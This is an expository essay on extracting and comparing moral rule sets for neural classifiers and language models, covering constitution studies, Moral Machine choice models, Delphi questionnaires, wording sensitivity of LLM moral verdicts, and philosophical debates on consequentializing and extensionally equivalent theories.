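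*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem when three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's written specification for its models. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One answer was a detailed science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change. One model, o3, found that the curriculum introduced no scientific falsehoods, but the evaluators reached opposite conclusions about whether it complied. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than to mistakes.

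### Different constitutions with similar scores

Clifford and colleagues also compare two constitutions for PRISM, one discovered by DeepSeek v3.1 and one by GPT-4o-mini. The constitutions scored 65.7% and 66.0% on 400 test pairs, a difference well within sampling error. The DeepSeek list includes principles about understanding the user's concern, the context of personal relationships and staying true to a fictional character. The GPT-4o-mini list favours answers that invite the user to say more, give practical advice on cash flow or recommend regular maintenance.

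Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the scores were so close, so it does not show how common such ties are. Each model also applied its own constitution, so the tie is between two complete systems, and one constitution might beat the other if the same model applied both. The comparison does not include a judge with no principles, so how much either constitution contributed is unclear. The number of other constitutions that would score as well is also unknown, because nobody can enumerate every possible sentence the way TreeFARMS enumerates trees.

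### Clearer principles and an order of priority

A defender of written principles can reply that these lists were badly drafted. Many of the original principles in Clifford and colleagues' study apply to few pairs or are vague, such as one that favours "more specific and professional language". ICAI+ tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and discards those that rarely apply or are too often wrong. It then has the discoverer revise mediocre principles using examples where they succeed and fail. The revised principles often contain exceptions. One favours concrete details except when the user has asked for brevity.

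Refinement raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4%, removing about a fifth of their disagreement. Each average has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Refinement also narrowed the accuracy gap between them from 3.8 points to 0.9, so an analyst can now use the transparent majority vote while losing almost no accuracy. But the judge and the vote still make different choices on 21.6% of pairs. Refinement hardly changed how much different models agreed on a principle's vote, and their agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

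In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) report a much larger improvement from rewording. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Many of these rules are closer to moral principles than a preference for bullet points is. Five models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the answers.

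He and colleagues then had a language model reword five rules that had caused particular disagreement. To test the new versions, they asked a single model to apply each rule under 12 interpretive strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of the 12 readings that lead to verdict y. Unanimity gives 0, an even split gives 1, and one dissenting reading out of 12 gives 0.41. Before rewording, the five rules had average entropies from 0.27 to 0.41 on 5,000 conversations. Afterwards, the averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.10.

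For example, one original rule required answers to discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty, while the reworded rule forbids answers that promote or condone them. On a strict reading, a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does not oppose these things, but it plainly complies with the new one. The new rule is clearer but also requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still matches its author's intention.

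The result is more useful for drafting rules than for extracting them, because a drafter can choose whichever meaning is easiest to apply consistently, while an extracted rule has to match a classifier that already exists. An analyst who rewords an extracted rule has to measure its fidelity again, since the clearer wording may describe the classifier incorrectly. He et al. also measured the improvement within one model, so it does not show that different models would agree as closely on the new wording.

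Legal systems deal with conflicts between rules partly by ranking them. He and colleagues give the example of the United States Constitution, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Constitutional AI provides no such ranking, since the model works with one randomly chosen principle at a time. The priority vote in Clifford and colleagues' study does use a ranking, which determines how a given set of marks is combined. With refined principles, it was right on 62.5% of pairs, three points below the judge. Clifford and colleagues did not give the judge a written ranking, and He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, so neither study measured how much a written ranking would help a language model.

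In the consent example, the order "consent, then harm, then deception, otherwise permissible" determines a verdict for all eight combinations of features, so the three principles have a definite fidelity once someone has marked the features of each case. The order does not settle whether the tattooist's customer consented, and a further rule about consent would also need interpreting, a regress philosophers have long debated. The analyst can measure how often this matters by asking several people or models to mark the same cases and counting those in which a different mark would reverse the verdict.

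## Using new cases to separate the rivals

When several rule sets fit a network equally well, an analyst can look for cases on which they disagree and run the network on those cases. This requires no retraining and no access to the weights. But the analyst can use the network's answers to choose between the rule sets only if those answers depend on the features in the rules, and the evidence from real moral classifiers is mixed on whether they do.

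### Finding a separating case

For trees, the analyst can find separating cases without consulting the network. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a list of answers, such as "no deception, no harm". The analyst pairs every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that gives the opposite verdict, and checks whether a single case could satisfy both lists. Rule A (wrong without consent) has two leaves and Rule B (wrong with deception, or with harm and no consent) has four, which gives four pairs to check:

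| Leaf of Rule A | Leaf of Rule B | Could one case satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| No consent: wrong | No deception, no harm: permissible | Yes, the solitary walk |
| No consent: wrong | No deception, harm, consent: permissible | No |
| Consent: permissible | Deception: wrong | Yes, deception with consent, with or without harm |
| Consent: permissible | No deception, harm, no consent: wrong | No |

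The two compatible pairs cover all three combinations missing from the 100 cases. The method remains practical with thirty features, because two trees with 20 leaves each have at most 400 pairs of leaves, however many combinations of features exist. If no pair is compatible, the trees agree in every possible case, so no query can separate them.

With more than two rivals, the best question is one that divides them evenly. In the consent example, three questions reduce eight functions to one, because each question halves the number left. At that rate, 29 questions would be enough for the 440 million trees in the restaurant dataset. Real rivals seldom divide so evenly. If each of 100 rivals has an exception for a different case, a question about one of those cases will usually eliminate only one rival, and the analyst may need 99 questions.

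A rule may be false even if it correctly predicts an answer that its rival gets wrong. Of the eight possible sets of answers to the three questions, six refute both Rule A and Rule B. An analyst who asks only about the walk will keep one of the two rules and may never find out that it fails on other cases.

### What the three questions assume

Three questions are enough only if the network's verdict depends only on harm, consent and deception. If the network takes text as input, the analyst has to submit a described case, and any description includes many other details. For example, a magician fools an audience that has paid to be fooled, and a shopkeeper invents a romantic history for a rug that a customer then buys at a fair price. Both acts involve deception and consent without harm. If the network classifies the first as permissible and the second as wrong, whether the analyst rejects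 Rule B depends on which case they happened to submit.

The remedy is to submit several varied cases for each combination. If the verdicts differ, the description lacks a feature that affects the network's verdict, perhaps whether the person expects to be deceived, and the analyst can add it. If the verdicts agree, there may still be exceptions. For example, if 26% of all cases of harmless deception with consent would get the opposite verdict, ten random cases would still all get the majority verdict about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Thirty random cases would miss the exceptions equally often if just under 10% of all such cases were exceptions.

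Separating cases also probably differ from the network's training data. They come from gaps in the sample, and if the sample resembles the training data, the network had no such cases to learn from either. Its verdict on deception with consent then depends on what it learned from other cases, and copies trained from different starting weights may disagree about it. The verdict still refutes any rule that predicts a different one for this network, but it is a poor guide to the human judgments behind the training data unless several retrained copies agree on it.

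### Choice models for the Moral Machine

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used disagreements between a network and a readable model to improve the readable one. The data were 12,478,340 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom an autonomous car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. In each of these decisions, an empty car must hit the pedestrians on either the left or the right. The pedestrians are of twenty types, including girls, doctors, criminals and dogs, and may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

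Their readable model is a choice model, which gives each side of the road a value:

v(side) = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here lᵢ is 1 if character i is on that side and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the weight of that character. Likewise, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side, and λₘ is the weight of the principle. The model then turns the two values into a probability:

P(save left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

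If the left side is worth one unit more than the right, for example, the model predicts that 73% of people will save it.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted four versions. The first gives every character the same weight, and the second has one weight for humans and one for animals. The "utilitarian" version gives each character its own weight. The "expanded" version adds two principles that lower a side's value if the car must swerve to save it or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. For comparison, they also trained a feedforward network, which passes signals only from input to output. It had 42 inputs (the twenty characters on each side, the car's position and the signal) and three hidden layers of 32 units. They trained every model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

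| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57.1% |
| Animals and people | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 73.2% |
| Expanded | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

Accuracy here means how often a model's predictions match individual decisions. No model could reach 100%, because people who faced the same dilemma chose differently. The network's lead appeared only in samples of more than about 100,000 decisions.

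To find out what the expanded model was missing, the researchers grouped the decisions by dilemma and looked for dilemmas where the network predicted people's choices much better than the model did. The table shows four of the ten they list, with the percentage of people who saved the left side and each model's prediction.

| Left side | Right side | People | Choice model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
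| Pregnant woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Old woman crossing illegally | Cat crossing legally | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| Old man crossing legally | Boy crossing illegally | 35.0% | 64.7% | 34.1% |
| Man | Boy | 11.3% | 41.7% | 9.7% |

Eight of the ten are separating cases. In the other two, including the one with the man and the boy, both models favour the same side and differ only in how strongly they favour it.

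The choice model goes wrong in the first two rows because it penalises the woman's side twice, once because she is crossing illegally and again because the car must swerve to save her. Together, these penalties outweigh the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle for dilemmas that set humans against animals, and another for those that set old against young. They added four more for other contrasts that the game's designers had built in: more lives against fewer, fat against fit, male against female, and high against low status. With these six principles, the choice model's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the network's 77.4%.

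More than one repair to the model can fit the same list of failures. In all five dilemmas that led to the principle about humans and animals, the human crosses illegally and the animal legally. "Favour humans over animals" would correct the predictions, but so might "ignore the signal when one side has only animals". A dilemma without a signal would distinguish the two repairs, because the first would still raise the value of the human's side and the second would change nothing.

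### Whether the network constructs the same principles

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the network constructs the six principles for itself out of the raw characters. The two accuracies cannot establish this, since they do not even show that the models usually make the same choice. Suppose both models are wrong on w% of decisions. The network is wrong on 22.6% in all and the choice model on 22.9%, so the network alone is wrong on 22.6 − w and the choice model alone on 22.9 − w. As with the promoter network and its tree, these two rates add up to the rate of disagreement:

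disagreement = (22.6 − w) + (22.9 − w) = 45.5 − 2w

If the network and the choice model are never wrong on the same decision, they disagree on 45.5% of decisions. If the choice model is wrong whenever the network is, both are wrong on 22.6% of decisions and they disagree on only 0.3%. The choice model's fidelity to the network, the share of decisions on which they agree, could therefore be anywhere from 54.5% to 99.7%.

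Two models fitted to the same data are unlikely to disagree on nearly half of it, but moderate disagreement would hardly affect their accuracy. When people split 51 to 49 on a dilemma, a model that predicts "left" and one that predicts "right" disagree about every decision, yet their accuracy differs by only two points. Comparing the two models' predictions on the test dilemmas would have measured fidelity directly, but the researchers give no overall figure for it.

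Better evidence comes from a second network trained with the six problem types as extra inputs. It beat the original on small datasets but performed identically on large ones. The characters already determine the problem type, so the extra inputs add no information and only save the network from having to derive the type. The comparison therefore suggests that the problem types help predict people's decisions, and that with enough data the original network gets the same benefit without being given them.

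It does not show how the network gets that benefit. One internal signal might respond to every dilemma between humans and animals, or the network might make a separate adjustment for each pairing of a human character with an animal. Telling these apart requires examining the network's internal states, as researchers did in 2026 with a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) trained on Moral Machine dilemmas.

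The claim that the network follows just these six principles also conflicts with two patterns the researchers found next, neither of which the six-principle model could represent. The remaining errors suggested that people favour humans over animals only slightly, or not at all, when all the humans are criminals. People also gave swerving a different weight in different types of dilemma.

### Comparing the rules with the network instead of the data

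A follow-up paper, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), turned the search into a general method. Researchers using scientific regret minimization look for a readable model's failures by comparing its predictions with a network's rather than with people's recorded decisions. In the terms used for extracted rules, they look for failures of fidelity to improve accuracy.

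The argument for doing this concerns noise. Suppose the recorded decisions are y = f(x) + noise, where f is the pattern the researchers want to find and the noise has variance σ². If the readable model predicts g(x), its expected squared error is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term measures what the model has missed, and the second is noise that would remain even if the model had missed nothing. In a large dataset, the biggest individual errors are often mostly noise. The network's predictions smooth out much of that noise but have their own errors, so they are a better standard than the raw data only if those errors are small enough. The researchers treated them as small enough once the network outperformed the readable model.

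In one dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill the humans, whereas the choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of people made that choice. An analyst who worked from the data would have treated this result as the choice model's worst failure and might have invented a principle to explain it.

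Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to 15,226,477 decisions and needed four rounds to match the network's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Characters, swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Six problem types added | 76.0% |
| Further types added, such as doctors against other humans | 76.4% |
| Two-way combinations of principles added | 76.4% |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8% |
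| Neural network | 76.8% |

The six problem types closed only a third of the gap here, compared with almost three quarters in the first study. Matching the network took a much longer list that included exceptions and combinations. The earlier near-tie therefore made the network look simpler than it probably was. Two models that are each right 76.8% of the time could disagree on up to 46.4% of decisions.

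A person also had to group the failures and name the principle behind each group. The researchers see this as a safeguard against meaningless features, but someone else might have grouped the same failures differently and produced an equally accurate list.

They then preregistered predictions from three of the resulting patterns and tested them on new participants. The first pattern was that people protect criminals less than other humans. When choosing between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The second was that people are more lenient about illegal crossing when a group contains only children than when an adult is with them. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons they had predicted would not be. The third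 was that people treat crossing without a signal almost like illegal crossing when the car is heading for a man instead of a woman, or a large person instead of an athlete. All eight results matched the predictions.

The predictions could have failed, so their success is good evidence that the patterns exist in people's decisions. It is only indirect evidence about the network, which was used to find the patterns but might have learned them as separate adjustments.

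### Moral questionnaires for Delphi

Delphi gave researchers an early chance to test a network against whole moral theories. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) adapted psychological questionnaires and submitted them through Delphi's public website. They could see only a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase.

Fraser and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison by Delphi's developers did not show which moral principles Delphi follows. Delphi had rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would agree. A deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, probably would too, since killing four people is worse than killing one. But the deontologist would say that running over one person to save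 four is still wrong, and the utilitarian would say it isn't. Asking whether that act is wrong can therefore separate the two theories in a way that comparing the acts cannot.

The researchers asked questions of the second kind with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Some of its nine statements concern impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and the rest concern instrumental harm, the belief that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Delphi endorsed every scenario that expressed impartial beneficence and none that expressed instrumental harm. A single score for utilitarianism would have placed Delphi somewhere in the middle and hidden this split. The result rules out a simple utilitarian code but does not establish a deontological one. A deontologist need not accept impartial beneficence, and many other codes would fit both sets of answers.

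Fraser and colleagues used the result to predict Delphi's verdicts on longer cases. They expected Delphi to reject diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, but it answered "It's ok." It did reject pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and it rejected all eight of the other dilemmas about sacrificing one person for the rest. A rule against instrumental harm matched nine of these ten verdicts. Fraser and colleagues suggest that the violent wording of "push him" may explain the difference between the bridge and the switch. A rule against using someone's body as a means could also explain it. A case in which a lever drops the man through a trapdoor onto the track would help separate these explanations, since it removes the push but still uses his body.

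Some of Delphi's answers contradicted each other. It disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions, but it also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. Its support for following the scriptures was 10 out of 10, but its support for following a religious tradition was only 3.5. In early tests with another questionnaire, it agreed with every statement and most rewordings, so the researchers had to write mildly opposed versions to find any differences.

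Delphi also classified 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. It may tend to answer "wrong" to anything odd. If so, an analyst who used an unusual case to separate the rival rules might get that answer because the case was odd, whichever rule was correct.

### Unstable answers from language models

The Moral Machine network and Delphi are older systems, and people increasingly take moral questions to general-purpose language models. An analyst can give these models any separating case that can be described in words, but their answers can change with the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had a separate model rewrite each dilemma without changing the conflict, then asked GPT-4.1,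 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (dilemmas on which three runs disagreed) | 8.3% |
| A sentence or trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions placed in the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
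| No instructions, only the dilemma | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than running the model again. Retelling a story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed about a quarter of the verdicts, and so did asking for the verdict in a different way. The last three figures come from 100 unedited dilemmas per model. The 55% is also less certain than the others, because the models answered freely and another model classified their answers. Two people who checked a sample of these classifications agreed with each other only 66.1% of the time.

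The verdicts had five categories, such as "no one at fault", and 58% of the verdict changes caused by rewriting reversed whether the narrator was to blame. If that share also holds for changes in point of view, about 14% of yes-or-no verdicts would reverse. Suppose two analysts ask such a model the three questions from the consent example but tell the stories from different points of view. If the reversals are independent, the analysts will get the same three answers, and so arrive at the same function, only about 63% of the time (0.859³).

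Asking about each case in several wordings and taking the majority verdict would help, but it would help least on contested cases, where rival rule sets probably often disagree and the analyst most needs help. Verdicts that blamed everyone changed in 50.6% of rewritten cases, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. Four models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test.

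These rates may differ in newer models. But any language model's verdict on a dilemma depends on the instructions and the wording as well as the weights, so an extracted rule set describes a model together with a prompt.

When a change of wording adds morally relevant information, a new verdict is not a sign of noise. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They made the benefits of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, each kind of change shifted human answers in the same direction, and the shift was largest when the people at risk were close to the decision-maker. If a rule set doesn't record relationships,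 the shifts they cause will look like noise, as Delphi's verdicts on killing a bear did.

Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms and with the two options in both orders, ten times per combination, to keep wording effects out of these comparisons. The 60 answers give a probability instead of a single verdict. An analyst can use the same method on separating cases. However, if the true probability is 50% and the answers are independent, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.25 / 60), or 6.5 percentage points. A five-point shift is therefore too small to detect in one dilemma and shows up only in an average over many.

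It is not always clear whether a change of wording is relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter how intentional an act seems. The same difficulty weakens *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which reports contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers compared within one ethical stance. The researchers asked three small open models about four scenarios, with three prompts for each stance. The 78% is seven of the nine pairs about lying to a mother with dementia. Over all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted under deontological prompts and 7 of 36 under utilitarian ones.

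The prompts also raised different considerations, with one deontological prompt stressing the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In the pair of answers that Nokhiz and colleagues work through, neither reached a clear verdict, and the supposed conflict was a difference in how they described the basis for a decision. The study shows that these models can shift their emphasis with the prompt, but it is weak evidence that they contradict themselves.

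With enough comparisons, a separating case can still reveal a small difference between rules. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten language models which of two people was morally better. They first described each person by one act and turned the models' choices into Elo ratings, the scores used in chess. They then did the same for 160 profiles that each combined two acts. If a model adds up a person's acts, as the choice model adds up characters, the sum of the two acts' ratings should predict the profile's rating. The sum explained 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings.

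Almost any rule that counts both acts would fit this result about as well as an additive rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared two groups of profiles whose sums were nearly equal on average. One group combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the other combined two minor virtues. An additive rule should rate the groups about equally, but all ten models rated the first group higher, by 35 points on average. Under the standard Elo formula, a profile from the first group would therefore win 1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)), or 55%, of direct comparisons. One choice between two such people would give almost no evidence about which rule a model follows, but the pattern over thousands of choices is evidence against simple addition in every model tested.

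## Rule sets that give the same verdict in every case

New cases can separate two rule sets only if the rules disagree somewhere, and some rule sets never do, however differently they read. Rule B of the consent example makes an act wrong if there is deception, or harm without consent. An analyst could rewrite it as an ordered list, which the reader follows from the top until a line applies:

1. If there is deception, the act is wrong.
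2. Otherwise, if there is consent, it is permissible.
3. Otherwise, if there is harm, it is wrong.
4. Otherwise, it is permissible.

The analyst could also turn Rule B into a scoring system. Harm counts −1, consent +1 and deception −4, and an act is wrong if its total is below zero.

| Features present | Where the list stops | Score | Verdict of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | line 4 | 0 | permissible |
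| C only | line 2 (consent) | +1 | permissible |
| H only | line 3 (harm) | −1 | wrong |
| D only | line 1 (deception) | −4 | wrong |
| H and C | line 2 (consent) | 0 | permissible |
| H and D | line 1 (deception) | −5 | wrong |
| C and D | line 1 (deception) | −3 | wrong |
| H, C and D | line 1 (deception) | −4 | wrong |

Every verdict matches Rule B's. The cases cover every combination of harm, consent and deception, so the three versions are extensionally equivalent, meaning that no case can distinguish them.

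### One codification or several

If a codification is only a way of producing verdicts, these three are the same codification in different notations. Counting them separately would also let the count grow without limit, because anyone can make a new version by adding a line that changes no verdict.

But the versions give different reasons why an act is wrong. Suppose the customer who asked for the tattoo validly consented, even though the tattooist lied about her training. Under the ordered list, the act is wrong because of the deception, and consent is never considered. Under the scoring system, his consent counts in her favour, but the deception outweighs it.

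This can mislead an analyst who wants to know how often each feature is responsible for a verdict. Of the 50 "wrong" verdicts among the original 100 cases, the list attributes 35 to deception and 15 to harm. An equivalent list could begin with "if there is harm without consent, the act is wrong" and check for deception next. It would attribute 45 verdicts to harm and only five to deception, because 30 of the acts involve both. Deception therefore accounts for 70% or 10% of the "wrong" verdicts, depending on the order of the lines.

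Equivalence also depends on which questions the analyst can put to the classifier. If the scores were −3 for harm, +3 for consent and −4 for deception, every act would get the same verdict as before. But some classifiers also choose between two acts. With the original scores, harming someone without consent (−1) ranks above deceiving someone who has consented (−3). With the new scores, the totals are −3 and −1, so the ranking reverses. An analyst should check whether the classifier accepts such comparisons before concluding that two rule sets are equivalent.

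Moral philosophers have argued about the same problem on a larger scale, asking whether two moral theories that agree about every possible act are really two theories.

### Rewriting a duty as a ranking of outcomes

According to consequentialism, an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Other theories forbid certain acts, such as breaking a promise, even when the outcome would be better. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier described a simple way to rewrite such a theory in consequentialist terms. The method, known as consequentializing, takes whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant and counts them as features of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten version counts a broken promise as a bad outcome. Douglas Portmore later defended the claim that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist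 counterpart with the same verdicts.

This requires a broad notion of an outcome, since having lied is not an effect of lying in the way that the victim's later distrust is. Baumann (2025) explains in *Going Algorithmic* that most consequentializers now count as part of the outcome everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the fact that the agent performed it.

Counting broken promises as bad outcomes does not by itself reproduce the verdicts of common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Common sense forbids this, but if all broken promises are equally bad, two are worse than one, and Abe ought to break his. Giving Abe's promise extra weight does not help, because Bert would then have to break his own promise if that were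 needed to protect Abe's, whereas common sense requires each person to keep his own. Baumann makes this point about a similar case. Consequentializers therefore usually let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. Abe ranks outcomes in which he himself breaks a promise especially low, and Bert does the same with outcomes in which he breaks one.

The ranking may also have to vary with time. Suppose Abe will break two of his own promises tomorrow unless he breaks one today. Many non-consequentialist theories also forbid him from breaking the one today. In the table, each broken promise has a badness of 1, except where a ranking multiplies it by ten.

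| Ranking | Abe breaks one, or Bert and Carl break one each | Abe breaks one today, or two tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1 against 2: break it | 1 against 2: break it |
| Abe's own promises count tenfold | 10 against 2: keep it | 10 against 20: break it |
| Only promises Abe breaks today count tenfold | 10 against 2: keep it | 10 against 2: keep it |

Only the last ranking reproduces the duty in both situations, but it would still require Abe to break his promise if doing so prevented eleven other people from breaking theirs. For an absolute duty, Dreier proposed giving the agent's own breach priority over everything else, so that no number of broken promises by others could outweigh it.

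The conversion may also work in the other direction. Baumann describes how one could "deontologize" a consequentialist theory by turning its verdicts into commands to do some acts and avoid others. The crudest version has one command for every act, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan compared to a shopping list. It corresponds to a plain table of eight verdicts. Baumann suggests shortening the list with general duties that can outweigh one another, then adding a non-consequentialist explanation. In Portmore's example of such an explanation, a Kantian could hold that we treat people as ends in themselves if and only if we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. This Kantian would agree with the utilitarian about every act, but for a different reason.

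### Theories that resist the procedure

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentializing has limits. He treats each choice as a choice between possible worlds and represents a theory by the worlds it makes right for each agent in each choice. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right options are always the highest-ranked ones available. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

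- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is never right in any choice that includes x.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality. Suppose that only Abe breaks a promise in one world, and only Bert and Carl break promises in another. If Abe has to choose between these worlds, he must choose the second, but Bert must choose the first. Theories with absolute prohibitions violate the condition about dilemmas if the prohibitions can conflict.

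Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is satisficing utilitarianism, under which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the cut-off is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the one with 80 is wrong. If an option with 60 replaces the one with 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the options with 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking fits both choices, because the option with 100 would have to rank above the one with 80 in the first and level with it in the second.

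Consequentializers can reply that Abe and Bert should have different rankings. Brown considers a single ranking of worlds paired with persons, which would also compare worlds from Abe's standpoint with worlds from Bert's. Nobody ever has to choose across standpoints, so changing these comparisons doesn't affect any verdict. Many rankings therefore fit the verdicts equally well, and Brown concludes that there is no one thing, "the good", that everyone ought to maximise.

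This result shows only that a counterpart with agent-relative rankings fails Brown's definition of consequentialism. The counterpart still gives the right verdicts about Abe and Bert, and a consequentializer could give up the requirement of a unique good. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard goes further and argues, against Brown and others, that even agent-neutral value is logically consistent with duties like Abe's.

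### Separating a theory's verdicts from its reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, developed a notation that keeps verdicts and reasons apart. A theory's deontic content is a record of which options are permissible in each context. Its reasons structure has two parts. A relevance function N picks out the properties that matter in a given context, and a weighing relation ⊵ determines which sets of properties at least match which others. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, the permissible options are

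R(K) = { x available in K : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y available in K }.

In other words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties at least match those of every alternative.

An example from Amartya Sen shows why the properties may have to depend on the context. A polite guest does not take the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium or the small slice when offered a big, a medium and a small one, but must take the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No fixed ranking of slices fits both choices, because the medium slice would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it. Dietrich and List represent the rule by treating politeness as a relevant property, and whether taking a slice is polite depends on the other slices on offer.

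Someone who wants to keep a ranking could describe each slice together with the selection it came from, so that no option appears in two choices. Dietrich and List show that this always works, but the ranking then only restates the verdicts. Their own notation becomes trivial in the same way if "being option x in context K" can count as a relevant property. A theorist therefore has to decide beforehand which properties could matter, much as an analyst has to choose the features for an extracted rule set.

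Several reasons structures can produce the same verdicts, which Dietrich and List call the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. One of their examples is ethical egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests. An egoist could hold that Abe's welfare matters when Abe chooses and Bert's when Bert chooses, so that different properties matter for different people. Dietrich and List classify this version as relativist and consequentialist. The egoist could instead hold that one property, the chooser's own welfare, matters for everyone, which they classify as universalist and non-consequentialist. It seems unlikely that two egoists would argue over which version is right, so a difference in reasons structure need not be a real disagreement.

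The versions of Rule B differ on a point that people do argue about. Rule B fits the framework if each case is treated as a choice between performing the act and refraining. In the scoring system, consent adds one point whatever else is true of the act. Dietrich and List call such a theory atomistic. But Rule B could also sort acts into just two grades, wrong and permissible, with no differences within a grade. Consent then makes no difference to a harmless act, but it moves an act of harm without deception from wrong to permissible. This version is holistic, meaning that a property's contribution depends on which others are present. Dancy's particularism includes this kind of holism, and here a classifier's verdicts on single acts cannot show whether the classifier is holistic.

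Other patterns of verdicts rule out simple addition. Dancy observes that the illegality of an act is sometimes a reason against it and sometimes, as in a protest, a reason for it. Suppose a classifier returns "wrong" for breaking a just law and for obeying an unjust one, and "permissible" for the other two combinations. Let a be the score for breaking the law and b the score for the law's being unjust, with totals below zero counting as wrong. Then a and b must both be negative, so a + b is negative too, and the additive rule returns "wrong" for breaking an unjust law, where the classifier returns "permissible". An analyst could restore an additive rule by inventing a single feature, "responds to the law as justice requires". Dietrich and List accept that redefining properties can make any theory atomistic, but they consider the result artificial.

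### Two notations for one theory

Dreier holds that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, as 100 °C and 212 °F do. He thinks only the verdicts of a moral view matter. He argues that "a better outcome" has no firm meaning apart from its role in guiding choice, so ranking Abe's broken promise low adds nothing of substance to forbidding him to break it.

Portmore objects that a moral theory also specifies what makes acts right, so two theories can differ even if they give the same verdicts. Baumann supports this with an example from Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Frances Kamm traces the prohibition on harming people to their inviolability, a status that no act can give or take away. A consequentialist counterpart would instead assign negative value to outcomes in which someone violates a person. One can dislike such outcomes without accepting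 Kamm's claim about persons.

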